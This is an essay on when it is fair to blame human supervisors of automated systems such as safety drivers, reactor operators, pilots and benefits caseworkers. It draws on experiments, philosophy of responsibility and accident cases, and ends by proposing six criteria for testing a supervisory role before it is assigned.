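Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on sixty students in a simulated factory. The students judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle and a red or green signal from an automated system. Without the signal, half the students could have been right about 87% of the time, and the other half, who had a harder task, about 69%. Each student worked with one system that was right 87% of the time and another that was right 69% of the time. The table compares the students' actual share in the decisions with the share that would have earned the best scores.

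| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Best share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The less accurate students relied far too little on the more accurate system. They were worse than the system alone at telling defective items from good ones, so they would have done better to obey every signal. The same happened in a second experiment with thirty students, whose share was 43%.

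The students nevertheless rated their own contribution quite accurately. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with their actual share. But they did not necessarily know whether their contribution was helping. Students who were less accurate at the task correctly sensed that they contributed less with the better system, but they still contributed too much. Their ratings also depended more on how good the system seemed than on what they had actually done. After every item, the students learned whether they had been right, which is feedback that many supervisors never get.

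People who watch a supervisor seem to give too little weight to the system's role. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) had thirty students do a similar task while thirty others watched. Both groups rated the active student's contribution on a seven-point scale. The active students rated themselves 4.5 on average with the less accurate system and 2.5 with the more accurate one, while the observers' average ratings fell only from 4.2 to 3.1. These observers saw every signal, decision and result, so a manager who hears only about the accidents might misjudge a supervisor more seriously.

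People adjust their judgements of a human's responsibility when they are told how much the system did. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. Their average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 out of 7 to 4.44 and then 3.87 as the AI's part grew. However, the descriptions also made clear how much authority the human had, which a manager might not know after a real accident.

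Douer and Meyer suggest that supervisors, and the people who judge them, regularly receive figures on how well the person and the system perform. The dairy's managers might have judged the operator less harshly if they had known that only one alert in about 3,900 was false.

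## When is it unfair to blame the supervisor?

Most people questioned at the cheese factory blamed an operator for obeying a false alert, although obeying alerts was the best policy available. Blaming the operator seems unfair because anyone who followed that policy would eventually ruin some milk. Philosophers often express this idea as "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. The principle is not a complete defence for everyone with an impossible job.

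### An argument from impossibility

Suppose a safety driver is in the sixth hour of an eight-hour shift. Her attention drifts for a few seconds, and the car hits a cyclist. Her defence might run as follows:

1. If she had a duty to watch the road for eight hours without a lapse, she could have done so.
2. Nobody can watch a road for eight hours without a lapse.
3. She therefore had no duty to do so.
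4. It is fair to blame people only for failing in a duty.
5. It is therefore unfair to blame her for missing the cyclist.

The experiments on vigilance make the second step plausible. The first is more controversial. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) describes a doctor who can save only one of two patients. If ought implies can, the doctor has no duty to save both. Danaher follows the philosophers Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams in thinking this conclusion too easy, because the claim of the patient who dies still feels real. But hardly anyone would blame the doctor for that death, whether or not a duty remains. The driver can therefore rely on a narrower principle, that people deserve blame only for what they could have avoided. The philosophers Murray and Vargas use a version of this principle in *Vigilance and Control*. It also avoids a dispute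 with Cane, who thinks officials can have duties they are in no position to perform.

The argument is weakest at its last step. People blame the driver for not looking at the road during those few seconds, when she could have looked, not for failing to be perfect for eight hours. A person may be able to concentrate at any given moment but not at every moment, just as a good basketball player can make any given free throw but not five hundred in a row.

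Suppose a driver is attentive in 99% of the minutes of an eight-hour shift, and a lapse in one minute doesn't change the chance of a lapse in the next. The chance of getting through all 480 minutes without a lapse is 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or about 0.8%, so the driver is almost certain to have a lapse at some point in the shift.

The driver's critics are right that she could have looked, but that does not settle how much blame she deserves. Imagine a hundred equally careful drivers who each lapse for about five minutes in a shift. A cyclist appears during only one of those lapses, so the other 99 drivers are just as inattentive but luckier. If five minutes is the best anyone can manage, it is hard to see what the unlucky driver did wrong. If a lapse that long deserves a little blame, all hundred drivers deserve the same amount.

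A supervisor who is not to blame may still feel terrible. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, recall Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. It is appropriate for him to feel a regret that a bystander would not, but that regret is different from guilt.

It is therefore useful to compare the supervisor with a competent person working in the same conditions. Even a competent person's attention could drift for a few seconds in the sixth hour, so it would be unfair to blame a supervisor for that, but not for spending ten minutes watching a film.

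### When forgetting is a fault

It is puzzling that people ever deserve blame for a lapse, since they don't decide to have one. Murray and Vargas discuss a man called Randy, who promises to buy bourbon on his way to the office. He starts thinking about a paper he is writing, walks past the shop and arrives without the bourbon. His friend can reasonably criticise him, even though he never chose to break his promise.

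Murray and Vargas explain this by treating vigilance as an ability to become aware of relevant considerations when they matter. Randy had this ability, and it was reasonable to expect him to use it. They contrast him with Faye, who needs money and walks past a shop where she would have won a large prize as its millionth customer. She could easily have gone in, but she had no way of knowing about the prize, so nobody can criticise her for missing it.

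Their account seriously challenges the safety driver's defence. They argue that the meaning of "can" depends on why someone is asking. An engineer who asks whether a dam can hold back a flood wants a prediction. But an editor may predict that an author will miss a deadline and still insist that the author can meet it. If they are right, statistics showing that drivers will lapse do not prove that drivers cannot stay alert.

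However, the author could probably meet the deadline by starting earlier. Randy could have written himself a note or set a reminder on his phone, and Murray and Vargas count such measures as part of managing information well. But a driver cannot set a reminder for the moment the software will fail to recognise a cyclist. When nearly everyone fails however hard they try, and no ordinary precaution would help, a prediction of failure is good evidence about what people can do.

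Murray and Vargas also describe two circumstances in which a demand is unreasonable. First, a person may have good grounds for resisting the role, as a hopeless navigator does when friends insist on being led around a foreign city. Second, the surroundings may systematically prevent a competent person from performing well, as when a good navigator mistakes Amsterdam for Brussels. A long, uneventful watch seems to fit the second case, because it predictably impairs competent people. This extends their account, which does not discuss jobs of this kind, and the excuse covers only lapses that the long watch explains.

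People seem to take some account of circumstances when they judge others. In the experiments that Murray, Murray and colleagues report in *Responsibility for forgetting*, people's judgements of a forgetful person depended on how much stress the person was under, but not on how much the person cared about the forgotten task.

### A fair opportunity

A theory of blame also has to say how much ability is enough. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza base responsibility on responsiveness to reasons, which means recognising reasons for acting and acting on them. Brink and Nelkin adapt their ideas to distinguish three degrees of responsiveness:

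- Strong: the person recognises and acts on a sufficient reason whenever there is one.
- Moderate: the person does so regularly.
- Weak: there is at least one situation in which the person would do so.

If blame required strong responsiveness to reasons, everyone who did wrong would be excused, since they failed to act on a good reason. Weak responsiveness is too low a standard, because almost anyone would respond in some extreme situation. Brink and Nelkin therefore favour a moderate standard, which they admit is vague.

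Fischer and Ravizza require people to recognise reasons regularly but to have only a weak ability to act on them. They argue that this ability is "all of a piece", so that someone who can act on one reason can act on any. The legal scholar Stephen Morse similarly argues that addicts can resist their cravings because they would do so if someone held a gun to their heads. Brink and Nelkin answer with the case of a woman so afraid of public spaces that she would leave home only to escape imminent death. Her ability to flee doesn't show that she could have gone out on an ordinary day.

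It can be unfair to blame supervisors for a lapse in attention even if they could have stayed alert briefly under pressure. A threat might keep a tired driver alert for a few minutes, but that would be little evidence that the driver could stay alert for the rest of the shift. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call urging people to do better improved their performance only temporarily.

Brink and Nelkin's standard is a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, which has two parts. Normative competence is the ability to recognise what is wrong and act accordingly. Situational control is having a fair chance to use that ability in the circumstances. Their main example of losing situational control is coercion, but they also mention light too dim to see that someone needs help. The radiologist whose screen showed last month's scan was competent but lacked a fair chance to find the error.

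Both parts are matters of degree, so blame should also come in degrees. A driver who is tired after five hours and has a confusing display may be partly responsible for a collision that a rested driver with a good display would have avoided. Criminal courts are poorly suited to recognising partial responsibility, as Brink and Nelkin point out, because a verdict is generally either guilty or not guilty.

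The standard may also be too strict in some cases. Husak (2025) argues in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* that Brink's version of it cannot explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters. For example, a new caseworker might join an office where everyone approves the software's recommendations without reading them, and do the same. He could work out that this is wrong, so he has a fair opportunity to avoid it, but the thought has never occurred to him. Many people would blame him less than a colleague who knows it is wrong and does it anyway.

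### Faults that come earlier

Someone who has no control at the time of an accident may still be at fault for losing control earlier. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) gives the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too impaired for him to stop. He is still responsible, because he controlled whether to get drunk and should have known what might follow. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace responsibility for the accident back to an earlier choice.

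A safety driver who stays up all night before a shift resembles Dan, as does one who skips the training session on emergency braking and then brakes too late. A driver who notices that she is nodding off and carries on makes that choice only minutes before the accident. In each case the driver controlled the choice and could have foreseen the danger.

Whether accepting the job can count as the earlier choice depends partly on how precisely the person must foresee the result. Manuel Vargas raised this problem with the example of Jeff, who makes himself rude at fifteen to impress girls. As a middle-aged manager, Jeff dismisses employees cruelly, which he could not have foreseen as a teenager. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that he only needed to foresee that he would treat some people badly.

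Their reply is convincing for Jeff but raises a problem when applied to supervisors. Anyone who takes a monitoring job can foresee that they will miss something one day. If freely taking the job with this general foresight were enough for blame, every supervisor would be to blame for everything they missed.

Tracing blame to an earlier choice also requires that the choice was wrong, or at least careless. Dan should not have got drunk without another way to get home. An applicant who accepts a lawful job that the company describes as safe has done nothing comparable, although one who hides a sleep disorder has.

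The assigner often meets all three conditions. It controls shift length, the number of people in the car and the display design. It can read the research on attention, and it has records of every driver's lapses, while each driver knows only her own. A company that schedules drivers to work ten-hour shifts alone makes a careless choice with foreseeable results.

The supervisor and the employer can also both be at fault. Suppose the driver who felt sleepy carried on because the company deducts pay for unscheduled stops. She should have stopped, but the company should not penalise drivers for doing so. The larger the deduction, the less fair her opportunity to stop.

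Philosophers disagree about how much tracing can explain. Murray argues in *The Place of the Trace* that theories based on control cannot account for certain kinds of negligence without tracing. Many of the philosophers whom Murray and Vargas discuss doubt that it covers every case. It does not have to, because Randy's friend can still criticise him for forgetting even though he made no earlier mistake.

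### Does accepting the job make it fair?

Consent affects what is fair. A boxer who agrees to a fight cannot complain about being punched, and a diver may accept dangerous work for higher wages. An employer might likewise say that the supervisor read the job description, took the pay and could have refused.

Agreeing to run a risk is different from agreeing to do the impossible. A courier who promises to deliver parcels in London and Tokyo at the same moment still can't do it, though the courier may owe the customers a refund or an apology for making the promise. Likewise, a supervisor who signs a form saying "I will remain attentive at all times" takes on a duty to try, and perhaps a duty to speak up when her attention is failing.

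Accepting a role has some moral weight. According to Murray and Vargas, people want others to regard them as competent, and they accept criticism partly to show their competence. A radiologist who takes a hospital post can expect her colleagues to judge her as a radiologist. But she accepts the standard of a competent radiologist, and no contract can raise that standard above what competent radiologists achieve.

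The agreement also has to be informed and reasonably free. A company may know how often its software fails and how often earlier drivers fell asleep, while the applicant knows only that the job involves "monitoring the vehicle". Someone who needs the job to keep a visa has little chance to refuse the role, even with good reason.

Even a well-informed and willing driver can consent only for herself. The cyclist has not agreed to depend on a safeguard that does not work. The driver's consent can help determine how she and the company share the costs of an accident, but it does not make the safeguard adequate.

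The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens gave consent a much larger part in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). Responding to the worry that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, they proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to accept responsibility for its actions, even with no other causal link to them. In return, this person would enjoy the prestige of the office. They called this "blank check" responsibility.

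A volunteer can agree to pay compensation or resign if the machine does harm, but it is less clear that they can agree to be guilty. If a man offers to serve his brother's prison sentence for burglary, his brother is still the one who is guilty. A volunteer's promise to take the blame might also make designers and commanders less careful.

The proposal does little to justify blaming people in ordinary supervisory jobs. A general who accepts blame in advance for whatever a weapon does has advisers, information and perhaps the power to keep the weapon out of use. A safety driver on an hourly wage has none of these and gets no prestige in return.

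Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a better-grounded form of responsibility without fault. In their main example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. She cannot check every message, but she decides beforehand what the agent may do and when it must refer a matter to her. If the agent does harm, she has to answer for it even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this "strict moral answerability". It suits people who set a system's limits, usually the assigner, but not a supervisor who joins later and can only watch.

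### Who should do what

Even when nobody deserves blame, somebody has to compensate the cyclist and prevent the next collision. In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller asks who should put a bad situation right. He considers assigning that responsibility to whoever caused the situation, whoever is morally to blame, whoever is best able to help, or members of the victim's community, and argues that none of these principles is adequate on its own.

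Responsibility for a collision can fall on different people depending on whether we consider who caused it, who could have prevented it or who can pay compensation. Suppose an automated car hits a cyclist while a driver is supervising it. The driver, the software's developers and the company operating the car all helped to cause the collision. In the last two seconds only the driver could have prevented it, which may be why supervisors are given so many duties. Over the preceding six months the company could have done far more, by shortening shifts, slowing the car or adding a second person. The company can also afford to pay the cyclist. Anyone who assigns duties by considering only the last two seconds will therefore give the supervisor duties that others could perform better.

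Neelke Doorn, a philosopher of technology, compared several ways of assigning responsibility in *Responsibility Ascriptions in Technology Development and Engineering* (2012). She found a tension between giving responsibility to the people who will use it most effectively and giving it to those who can fairly bear it. Fairness matters because responsibility brings burdens. Tadros notes in *Distributing Responsibility* (2020) that many people think how responsible someone is affects whether it is fair to punish them or make them pay.

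Doorn suggests looking for fair procedures as well as fair results. For example, a company could ask its drivers to help write their list of duties, so they could object to an impossible one before anyone got hurt. This would work only if the drivers could object without risking their jobs.

### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often blame the supervisor long before anyone has examined whether the blame is fair. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a person in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that a human operator with limited control can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology.

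One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a relief valve opened and jammed, and cooling water drained through it. Backup pipes could not help because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

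The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

One headline read "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident", but the article mentioned the poor design of the control room only at the end. A presidential commission recommended better design but also concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Managers had known for weeks that a pipe was causing trouble but had not shut down the reactor to fix it. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

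Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers stopped protecting the aircraft from a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the pilots on Flight 447 raised it.

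The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to correct. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became acceptable again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

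American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. Elish attributes this focus partly to the rules. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these rules, an accident caused by a poor handover is therefore treated as the pilot's failure alone.

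Elish accepts that the actions of the staff at Three Mile Island led to the accident and made it worse, and that the pilots at first had enough time and knowledge to recover. Someone in a moral crumple zone can therefore be partly at fault. The blame is unfair because it exceeds that person's share of control, while others with as much control or more escape it.

Supervisors do not always take the blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the operators escaped blame because they could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and because the news became public only after months of inquiries had identified the cause. This explanation is plausible, but three accidents cannot show how often supervisors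 take too much of the blame.

### Whom people blame

Experiments can vary one feature of an accident at a time. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene.

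When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine, but when both did, they blamed the human more. In the first study, with 786 participants, the difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows the machine's average blame when both drivers made mistakes.

| Machine's role | Other driver | Blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Main driver | Machine | 68 |
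| Main driver | Human | 57 |
| Second driver | Machine | 68* |
| Second driver | Human | 53 |

\* Approximate: people blamed the two machines in an all-machine car about equally.

A second study, in which 382 people judged the shared-control cars, found a similar drop in blame for the machine compared with a fully autonomous car. The machine's average blame was 76 when it drove alone, 60 when a human supervised it and 49 when it supervised a human. Participants had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine does not explain the result.

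These findings support Elish only in part. They show that a human's presence reduces the blame that people place on the machine and its maker, but not that the human gets too much blame. The effect also disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The stories were short and simple, and they didn't mention long shifts or confusing displays that might have excused the driver.

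Supervisors' own sense of responsibility can be just as unreliable. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. A simulated AI system let some participants choose from all six actions and restricted others to four, two or one. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The correct action was always available in the first nine situations, but every action led to a crash in the tenth.

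Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, and also felt that they had known less and had less influence. Whether the others had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Nobody could have prevented the final crash. If participants had that crash in mind when they answered, those with more than one option felt more responsible even though they had no more power to avoid it.

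The participants were not experienced drone supervisors, and no real drone was at risk. Still, the result suggests that an assigner could make supervisors feel responsible by offering them several useless buttons, which are the kind of pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues describe. Faas and colleagues oppose such designs, and note that participants very rarely chose to reject every action, probably because that could not solve the problem.

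A 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, reports two experiments about an AI triage tool that wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority, and the patient dies. The 780 participants judged the tool, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse's ratings were similar whether the tool needed the nurse's approval or the nurse only had to intervene when necessary. Both sets of ratings were very different from those given when the tool ran without the nurse, by more than 1.39 standard deviations.

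That pattern is worrying for supervisors, because someone who approves each decision has a very different chance of catching an error from someone who watches a stream of them. Regulators and scholars treat this difference as important, but the public seems to notice mainly whether a human was there.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the tool was under meaningful human control. Such control required the tool to respond to the considerations that the relevant people would find decisive, and at least one person to understand the tool's abilities and limits. When the hospital had failed to ensure such control, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but did not blame the nurse any less. The effects for the IT staff and the board were small, explaining about 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings.

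It is not necessarily unfair to blame the board more for a bad design without blaming the nurse less, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them. But if the design also deprived the nurse of a fair chance to notice the error, the nurse should have been blamed less.

### Would less blame mean less care?

Some supervisors are at fault, and excusing them all could make others careless. Danaher describes a related fear that autonomous machines will let people avoid their responsibilities to others. Elish also thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

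The prospect of blame can affect what supervisors choose to do. A driver who expects to lose her job for using a phone is more likely to put it away, but the same threat is much less likely to prevent an involuntary lapse in her sixth hour of supervising. Blaming supervisors for deliberate neglect can therefore deter it, while blaming them for unavoidable lapses does not serve that purpose.

The same reasoning applies more strongly to assigners, because they have time to think when they choose shifts, staffing and displays. If the driver takes all the blame for a collision, the company has less reason to change these choices. Awad and colleagues similarly fear that if juries blame the machine less whenever a human also made a mistake, lawsuits may put too little pressure on manufacturers, and national safety rules may have to provide that pressure instead.

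A company can also expect supervisors to account for their lapses without punishing every one. When a driver reports that she drifted off in her fifth hour, the company has a reason to shorten the shift. But if she expects the report to get her dismissed, she will probably keep quiet, and the next driver will work the same hours.

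## How can a role be tested before it is assigned?

An assigner can check whether anyone can do a supervisor's job before giving it to someone. Research on attention, error detection and conflicting duties, together with the conditions for fair blame, suggests six things to check. The resulting test is a synthesis that nobody has validated as a whole, and anyone who uses it has to choose some of the pass marks.

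Whoever assigns the role should first write down what the supervisor is meant to do. The test is meant for people whose job is to catch or correct a system's errors. A receptionist who helps patients use a diagnostic program doesn't need to be able to find its mistakes, as long as nobody later claims that she was checking for them.

### The six criteria

| Criterion | Question | Evidence | Failure |
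|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible duties | Can the supervisor meet each duty without neglecting another? | A comparison of every pair of duties, and of what the organisation measures, rewards and punishes | Two duties conflict and nobody has decided which gives way |
| Enough time | Can nearly all qualified people finish a proper check or takeover in the time available, with a margin? | Timed trials in realistic conditions | The time needed plus the margin exceeds the time available |
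| Sustainable workload | Can typical qualified people keep this up for a whole shift, week after week? | Performance late in full-length shifts | Only exceptional people can keep up |
| Ability to detect errors | Do supervisors catch the errors that matter without rejecting too many correct outputs? | Trials in which the organisers know the right answers | Supervisors miss too much, their corrections do more harm than good, or nobody has measured either |
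| Authority and information | Can the supervisor see and change everything they will answer for? | Rehearsals of likely failures with the real screens and controls | The supervisor answers for something they cannot see or change |
| Freedom to stop, escalate or refuse | Can the supervisor do so without losing pay, standing or the job? | Pay rules, written protections, and what happened to people who did it before | Speaking up costs the supervisor more than keeping quiet |

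Psychologists measure role conflict with questionnaires that need answers from people already in the role. Before anyone holds the role, an assigner can compare its duties in pairs and ask people in similar jobs which demands clash.

For a takeover, the assigner can compare the time available with the time needed, as the American nuclear regulator does for manual actions during a fire. For review work, the time available per case is the length of the shift divided by the number of cases. In both, the assigner should time the kind of people who will do the job, not the engineers who built the system and know where to look. The trial should also include every step of a proper check, including opening the original file and writing reasons for a rejection.

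A short trial cannot show that a workload is sustainable, because people who can keep up a pace for an hour may not be able to by the sixth. The test should also measure what a typical person can do. If only one caseworker in twenty can keep up, a manager may hold her up as proof that the other nineteen are lazy. Whoever assigns the role should set the workload by what a competent person could do in the same conditions, which is also the fair standard for blame.

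One way to judge whether supervisors have enough authority is to check what input the system accepts from them. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, give the example of a route planner. If it offers the driver one route to accept or reject, they call the driver's part "trivial monitoring", because the driver can stop the process but not otherwise affect the result. A driver who chooses among several routes has more influence, and one who works with the planner from the start has the most. Being able to stop the process can still be a crucial safeguard, but it would be unfair to hold a driver who can do only that responsible for failing to find a better route.

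Chiodo and colleagues also list the ways human oversight fails, which gives a rough check on whether the six criteria cover enough. They class too little power, too little reaction time and unrealistic expectations as failures of the workflow, and fatigue, automation bias and "lacking courage" as failures of the human. The criteria cover all of these. However, whoever assigns the role is partly responsible for a lack of courage, because how much courage a supervisor needs depends on what happens to people who press the stop button. The criteria do not cover faults in the machine itself, which need separate tests.

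### Which criteria are necessary

A supervisor needs enough time, a demonstrated ability to detect errors, matching authority and information, and freedom to stop. Strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. A safety driver with excellent eyesight, full authority and a secure contract still cannot prevent a collision if braking in time requires a response within 1.5 seconds and the driver needs 2.7 seconds.

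The freedom to stop is necessary because the other criteria rest on forecasts the assigner makes before the job begins. The supervisor will often be the first to notice that a forecast was wrong. If reporting this is risky for the supervisor, the assigner may learn of it only from an accident.

An assigner can match a supervisor's authority and information to their responsibility by giving them more of both or by reducing their responsibility. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 reduces the responsibility of people in charge of self-driving cars by limiting the offences they can be guilty of while the car drives itself.

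Duties and workload are more flexible. A rule about which duty comes first can turn a conflict into an ordinary trade-off, and shorter shifts or more staff can make demanding work sustainable. Higher pay may compensate supervisors for being tired, but not the people their mistakes harm. An assigner can therefore offer higher pay for a heavier workload only if supervisors still meet the time and detection standards at the end of the shift.

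The pass mark for detection can also vary. A supervisor who catches 60% of errors may be good enough if a colleague checks the same outputs afterwards. If the colleague also catches 60%, and the two miss errors independently, together they catch 84%. They catch fewer if both tend to overlook the same kinds of error. An assigner may reasonably accept a low detection rate when other safeguards exist or the errors are minor, but must then judge the supervisor by that rate rather than expect every error to be caught.

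### A review queue with too little time

Overseers are often on a tight schedule and "have many cases to review", according to Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan (Noor Hindi, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, 2025). An invented example shows how the test accounts for this workload.

Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide claims, and one caseworker has to confirm or change each decision. The software makes 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift, or 28,800 seconds. The caseworker therefore has

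28,800 ÷ 400 = 72 seconds per decision.

Timed trials show that a proper check takes an average of four minutes, or 240 seconds. The caseworker can check only

28,800 ÷ 240 = 120 decisions,

and only by working without a break. The role fails the time criterion by a wide margin. Training would not rescue it, because the caseworker would have to work more than three times as fast.

The average also hides an incentive to confirm decisions. Suppose a caseworker takes three and a half minutes to confirm a decision and thirteen and a half to reject one, because rejections require written reasons. If the caseworker rejects one decision in twenty, the average is four minutes, but each rejection takes almost as long as four confirmations. A caseworker who has fallen behind can therefore catch up by rejecting fewer decisions.

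The office has several ways to respond. The table assumes that 20 of the 400 decisions are wrong, that a proper check catches 80% of errors, and that a 72-second skim catches 30%.

| Arrangement | Decisions reviewed each day | Errors caught | What the office can honestly say |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person skims everything | 400, briefly | 6 of 20 | Someone glances at every decision |
| One person checks a random sample | 120 | About 5 of 20 | Someone checks three decisions in ten |
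| The office handles fewer cases | 120 | About 5 of 6 | Someone checks every decision, but claimants may wait |
| Four people check everything | 400 | 16 of 20 | Someone checks every decision |
| No human review | 0 | 0 of 20 | Software makes the decisions |

Checking every claim takes 1,600 minutes a day. Four people have a total of 1,920 minutes, which leaves each person 80 minutes for breaks and difficult cases. If the office keeps one caseworker and handles fewer cases, 280 claims a day have to wait or go elsewhere. A single caseworker who also had 80 minutes for breaks and difficult cases could check only 100 claims, so both one-person figures of 120 are optimistic.

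Sampling protects few individual claimants. About 15 of the 20 wrong decisions would still go out each day, and any honest description of the scheme has to include this. Sampling is better at finding faults that recur. Suppose the software mishandles claims from people with two part-time jobs, and two such claims arrive each day. The chance that the caseworker checks a given claim and notices the error is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. Over a five-day week, ten such claims would arrive, and the chance of catching at least one error is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%. The office could then correct the fault, although most of that week's affected claimants would already have received a wrong decision.

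In this example, skimming everything catches slightly more errors than checking a sample, as it would whenever a skim caught more than 24% of errors. A skim might therefore be sensible to ask for, but it would be unfair to ask for one, call it a check and then blame the caseworker for the 14 errors that got through.

The office might prefer to stop claiming that a human reviews its decisions. In the European Union, this could break data-protection law, which restricts decisions about people based solely on automated processing. But a nominal reviewer may not satisfy that law either. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, interpret a ruling on credit scores by the EU's Court of Justice to mean that a decision can count as automated if the software's output was decisive, even when a person had the power to decide otherwise. If a caseworker confirms almost everything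 after 72 seconds, the office might therefore lack both a working safeguard and a legal defence.

### Checklists and trials

An auditor could check a supervisory role with a list of questions or by watching people do the work. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare these approaches for the EU's AI Act. Their sample checklist covers whether the supervisor has been told about the tendency to trust AI too much and has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Such a list is quick to complete, but it can make an organisation look compliant without showing that its oversight works. The physicians who had AI training but were still misled by planted errors would probably have passed this checklist.

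The alternative to a checklist is a trial in which supervisors monitor a system for a set period and are assessed on whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and correct the system accurately. This gives direct evidence, but it takes time and people who know how to design experiments. The results may not apply elsewhere, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the trial after software updates or changes of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a trial wherever the checklist gives no clear answer.

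Documents, interviews and rehearsals can reveal most conflicts between duties, missing authority and penalties for stopping. The other three criteria (time, workload and detection) should be tested in trials, because people's opinions of their own performance are a poor substitute for measuring it.

The organisers of a detection trial need to know where the errors are so that they can count the ones supervisors miss. Langer and colleagues do not say where these errors should come from, but planting them is the obvious method. The benefits office could prepare 1,000 past claims, 50 of them with wrong decisions, and have several caseworkers review them at the normal pace. If the caseworkers caught 40 of the 50, the measured detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The office could use the 950 correct decisions to measure how often the caseworkers rejected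 a right answer.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. The people who checked greenhouse-gas figures in *Bias in the Loop* caught most altered digits but missed most errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules, so a trial with only altered digits would have overstated how well they catch errors. The planted errors also have to be about as rare as real ones are at work, because people catch a larger share of what they are looking for when it is common. If the office plants errors during ordinary shifts, it must remove any that the caseworkers miss before sending decisions to claimants.

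If errors are as rare in a trial as in real use, a more reliable system needs a longer trial to show whether anyone can supervise it. At four minutes a case, reviewing 1,000 claims takes 67 hours, or a little over eight shifts. If the software were wrong only once in 200 decisions, the office would need 10,000 claims to include 50 errors, and the trial would take 83 shifts.

Some tasks have no agreed right answer against which to score a supervisor. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example in which a company selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The software's provider says the selection rate for a minority group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group, and here it is 75%. The result looks unfair by the provider's measure, but the employer may decide that the process was fair, and a court applying discrimination law is not bound by either view.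 A trial could still show whether supervisors notice and report such gaps, but not whether they judge fairness correctly.

Whoever assigns the role should set the pass mark before seeing the test results. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. For example, an office that learns its caseworkers catch 55% of errors will be tempted to decide that 55% is enough.

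### A template for describing the role

A trial requires a precise description of what the supervisor does, and Gaube and colleagues offer a template for writing it. The template first covers the task, including its goals and risks, and the AI system, including its known failure modes. It then covers the supervisors' abilities, authority, responsibilities, intentions and tools, along with constraints such as limited resources. Finally, it covers how and how often the supervisors monitor the system, assess risks, make decisions and intervene.

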